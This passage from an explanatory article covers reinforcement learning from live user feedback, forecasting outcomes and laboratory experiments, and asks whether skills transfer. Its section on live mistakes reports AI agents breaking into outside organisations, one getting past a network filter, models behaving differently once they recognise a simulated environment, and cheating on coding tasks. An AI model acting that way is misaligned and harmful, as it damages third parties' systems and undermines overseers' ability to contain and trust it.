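Training on live feedback is also inefficient. Federico Cassano, who leads the research on Composer, discussed the problem with Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, a developer can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same prompt, but a user's request produces only one, so GRPO has nothing to compare it with. The signal is also so noisy that training needs very large batches, and Cassano said this leaves GPUs idle for long periods.

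The model must also be good before this kind of training can start, because people won't use a bad one or give feedback on it. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use on simulated tasks first, and Dzhulgakov called the live stage "the cherry on top". Live training will probably get slower as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours, although each verdict should be more informative because it will cover a finished piece of work.

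### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting has a clear right answer that arrives late. A typical question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a certain day. The model gives a probability p, and once the outcome y is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the reward can be

r = −(p − y)²

The average of (p − y)² over many questions is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.

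Benjamin Turtel of Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates forecasting questions automatically, led two experiments using events that had already happened, reported in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) and *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead waited for the events to happen.

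| Experiment | Outcomes used in training | Who or what settles them | Wait during training | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from the betting site Polymarket, plus 100,000 generated questions | Polymarket, and an automatic system for the generated questions | None | 0.215 before, 0.190 after |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | A language model that reads later news | None | 0.247 before, 0.179 after |
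| Han and colleagues | About 2,600 | Programs that look up the result at its source | About a day | Improved in all three models |

In the 2025 experiment, a trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.190 on 1,265 test questions by combining seven forecasts (lower scores are better). This closed about 40% of the gap between its original score and the 0.151 that Polymarket's prices scored on the same questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202. Another version of the model, trained with a modified GRPO, scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

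The researchers had to change GRPO because the standard formula encouraged overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half the attempts in a group forecast 90% while the other half forecast 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so 90% is the better answer on average. But dividing by the group's standard deviation turns either gap into an advantage of +1 for the better-scoring forecast and −1 for the other. The 100% forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, for an average advantage of +0.8.

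The results showed the same bias. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range. Without the division, the share was only 7.9%, but the model sometimes mixed languages or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both to make longer training more stable.

The 2026 experiment used far fewer outcomes. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made four forecasts for each question, in batches of 32 questions, and one pass over the training set took 160 updates. The scores in the table are for 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site. A Qwen model about seven times as large scored 0.211 without the training.

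Much of the improvement in the Brier score came from better calibration. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 percentage points to 10. If the gap was about the same size at every level of confidence, narrowing it would account for roughly half the improvement, and the rest would reflect a better ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

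Both Turtel experiments avoided the wait by using past questions and hiding all news from after the forecast date. This works because a forecast doesn't change the event. The temperature in Dallas, for example, is the same whatever the model predicts. A developer can therefore have the model attempt a past question many times and grade all the attempts at once, much as with a coding task.

Forecasting questions are less reusable than mathematics problems, however. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers showed each question only once, because a model that sees a question again after learning the outcome can memorise the outcome instead of learning to forecast. The events also have to be recent enough that the model didn't read about them in pretraining.

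Han and colleagues ran the full cycle live for eight days. At 20:00 each day, their models searched the web and answered 500 questions due to be settled the next day. At 20:30 the following evening, programs looked up the outcomes, filled in the missing rewards and started the update. On average, the programs couldn't find 35.65% of the outcomes. The researchers discarded those questions, leaving about 320 a day.

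The three models, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, generally became more accurate from day to day. In some tests they beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. But they could look up betting odds, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that this could give the models a substantial advantage. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and repeat other people's forecasts. The design also discards any question that hasn't been settled by the next evening, which limits what the models can learn about slow events.

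### Learning from experiments

In laboratory science, the model's choices affect the result because it decides which experiment to run. Kourabi and Patel describe the plans of Periodic Labs, which wants to train an AI scientist in its own laboratory. The model would test an idea in increasingly accurate simulators, and then a physical experiment would supply the reward. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), Periodic says that autonomous laboratories would produce gigabytes of data per experiment, including negative results that scientists seldom publish.

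This is still a plan rather than evidence of improvement, and cost is a serious obstacle. Kourabi and Patel say a biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, or in many cases days. At $500 each, 64 experiments would cost $32,000, while Erdil and colleagues estimated $480 for 64 long attempts at a coding task. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million attempts, and the same number of $500 experiments would cost about $2.7 billion.

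Periodic also intends to use its experimental data for mid-training, so the model could learn from the measurements themselves as well as from a single score per experiment. Developers can also grade individual steps, which provides feedback sooner, but they then have to decide again what counts as a good step.

Models that design proteins have already learned from measured results. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* describes adapting direct preference optimisation by replacing human preferences with laboratory measurements of stability. *Steering generative models for protein design* cites similar work that steered a model towards brighter variants of the fluorescent protein CreiLOV. These models are weak evidence that the same approach would teach a language model to plan a research project, because they produce amino-acid sequences and one measurement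 can grade a whole design.

It can also be hard to verify whether an experiment succeeded. In 2023 a paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Training a model on the original assessments could have rewarded it for false discoveries.

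Connecting a finished model to a laboratory differs from training it on laboratory results, because the model can use the results during a project without any change to its parameters. OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction* describes linking GPT-5.4 to an automated chemistry laboratory, with the open-ended goal of improving a reaction.

### What live mistakes cost

Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that a bad attempt wastes some GPU time in simulation but reaches a real user when it happens live. An agent that can run commands and reach other people's computers can do more damage.

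In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

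OpenAI paused more training in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether the training has resumed.

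These incidents might make developers more cautious about training on live systems and so strengthen the preference for sealed tasks, but that is an inference. The Hugging Face attack and the chatbot query both began in settings that were supposed to be isolated, so they are at least as much a reason to improve isolation as to avoid live training.

Cassano said models in sealed tasks sometimes recognise that the environment is simulated and behave differently there, trying tricks that might earn a better reward. A developer who trains only in simulation could then misjudge how the model will act in production.

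### Work that happens only once

In the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks how a developer could train a model to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. The result may not be known for months or years, and nobody can then go back to the start, change one decision and see what happens, let alone do so thousands of times.

Suppose a candidate wins after a campaign of 500 decisions. The victory may have depended on an advertisement, a debate or an opponent's scandal, and one result isn't enough to tell which mattered. Another election would provide more evidence, but the voters, candidates and news would be different, so an approach that won the first might lose the second. Researchers call a setting that changes like this non-stationary, and Patel notes that learning in one without resets is a known open problem.

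He concludes that models need to learn much more from each experience. He says they learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person during training, though this figure is better read as an illustration than a measurement. He also thinks developers waste the experience their models already get. By his estimate, AI companies use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve customers, and this does almost nothing to improve the model, even though it encounters real organisations and makes real mistakes while serving them.

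Cursor's live training shows that a developer can recover some of that experience. It also illustrates Patel's complaint, because each update takes billions of tokens from many users, while a lawyer has to learn how to win cases from far less experience.

Forecasting has the same problem. A model could study thousands of past lawsuits and learn to predict which ones succeed. But the records don't show how a case would have gone if the lawyer had called a different witness or accepted a settlement. To learn which actions work, the model also needs data on what happens when someone acts differently.

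### The bet on transfer

Developers may not need to train on such work directly. Patel thinks the large AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will develop general skills, such as making a plan, noticing errors, finding missing information and working for weeks on a vague assignment. Those skills should be useful in a campaign even if the model has never trained on one.

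People rely on transfer too. Lyndon Johnson won his Senate seat in 1948 by drawing on other political experience and learning as he went, without having fought thousands of Senate races. A language model starts with what it has read about elections, companies and trials, so reinforcement learning might only have to teach it to use that knowledge well.

Supporters of the bet reply that it matters little how much more practice a model needs than a person, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They say it matters more how quickly the model learns within a session, and Patel grants that this has improved as developers have done more reinforcement learning.

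The same reasoning applies to learning on the job. New employees often need six months to become productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window, it might become productive in the same way without any change to its parameters. Supporters can also point to the history of language processing, where enough compute solved problems that researchers had considered fundamental.

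Patel calls the strength of this transfer an open empirical question, and he has two main objections. Lessons held only in context disappear unless training puts them back into the model, and a context that keeps growing as the model learns from more users would become impractical. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may perform worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei's remark is about text length, and a model could struggle with long text but still plan well.

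In his 2025 interview with Patel, Douglas treated the need for a separate environment for every skill as a matter of efficiency, since a developer can always use more compute for extra attempts instead of paying for graded steps. That is reasonable for mathematics but doesn't help with a campaign, where the model can't make repeated attempts.

### How far do skills carry over?

Some of the training runs described earlier partly test transfer. The largest Tülu 3 model got better at mathematics but slightly worse on a coding test after RLVR without a set of coding tasks. It had already scored above 95% on that test, so it had little room to improve, and the drop could be noise. Still, the result provides no evidence that training on mathematics improved the model's coding.

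DeepSeek's R1 is a more informative case, because its gains on contest problems barely extended to repairing real software, even though both require a model to write code that passes tests. If skills transfer so little between two kinds of programming, it is hard to be confident that they would transfer to courtroom work. However, R1 was trained on a few kinds of short task, and the bet on transfer depends on training with a much wider variety of tasks.

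Forecasting is further from mathematics. Turtel and colleagues started their 2026 experiment with a model that already reasoned at length before answering, but general reasoning ability was evidently not enough to make it a good forecaster. Its Brier score of 0.247 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. On the logarithmic score, which the researchers used as the reward, it earned −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have earned with the same constant answer.

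These figures can't show whether earlier training on mathematics helped a little, because there is no score for the same model without it. But the large improvement after 160 updates suggests that the model already had useful knowledge and needed direct practice to apply it. If that is typical, skills may carry over but become useful only after a modest amount of training on the new task. Running a company or a campaign doesn't produce even 160 batches of results for that training.

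Skills seem to carry over between closely related tasks. In the 2026 experiment, the Brier score improved by 0.068 on the questions people wrote for Metaculus, compared with 0.045 on automatically generated questions like those used in training. Han and colleagues trained only on yes-or-no questions and also found improvement on multiple-choice and numerical ones.

Research on physical tasks gives some reason for caution. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a language model wrote the reward for training a four-legged robot. When the researchers tuned that reward only in simulation, without varying conditions such as friction, the real robot did not move forward. The training conditions were too uniform, and supporters of the bet would say that more variety is the remedy. Another survey, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026),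 cites a 2025 study in which success at answering scientific questions did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory. The study compared the two abilities but did not test whether training one improves the other.

People in the industry mostly report partial transfer. One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed thought mathematics tasks transferred less well than others. Rane, of Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". Both work for companies that sell training tasks, and customers need more tasks if skills don't transfer. Cassano, whose company, Cursor, doesn't buy from such sellers, also doubted that large models become good at code through general ability alone, since their developers train them on a lot of code. He too has a commercial reason for his view, because Cursor's strategy is to specialise. None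 of them described a controlled comparison.

The purchases are consistent with what they say. OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites to teach computer use instead of relying on mathematics and code, and Kourabi and Patel attribute better slides and spreadsheets to additional reinforcement learning. If a model has practised office work, higher scores on office work are poor evidence of transfer. But the purchases aren't evidence against the bet either, since the bet calls for a wide variety of tasks.

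The clearest sign of broad transfer is Anthropic's 2025 research linking learning to cheat on coding tasks with misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Habits can evidently spread well beyond the tasks where a model learns them, so useful ones such as persistence or checking one's work might spread too. But a campaign manager or a trial lawyer also needs judgement about particular people and circumstances, which a model can't easily learn from repairing software.

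The bet would be hard to test on the work Patel has in mind, for the same reason that it is hard to train models on that work. If a model ran a company and the company succeeded, observers would have only one result and could not rerun the same company with a different model in charge.
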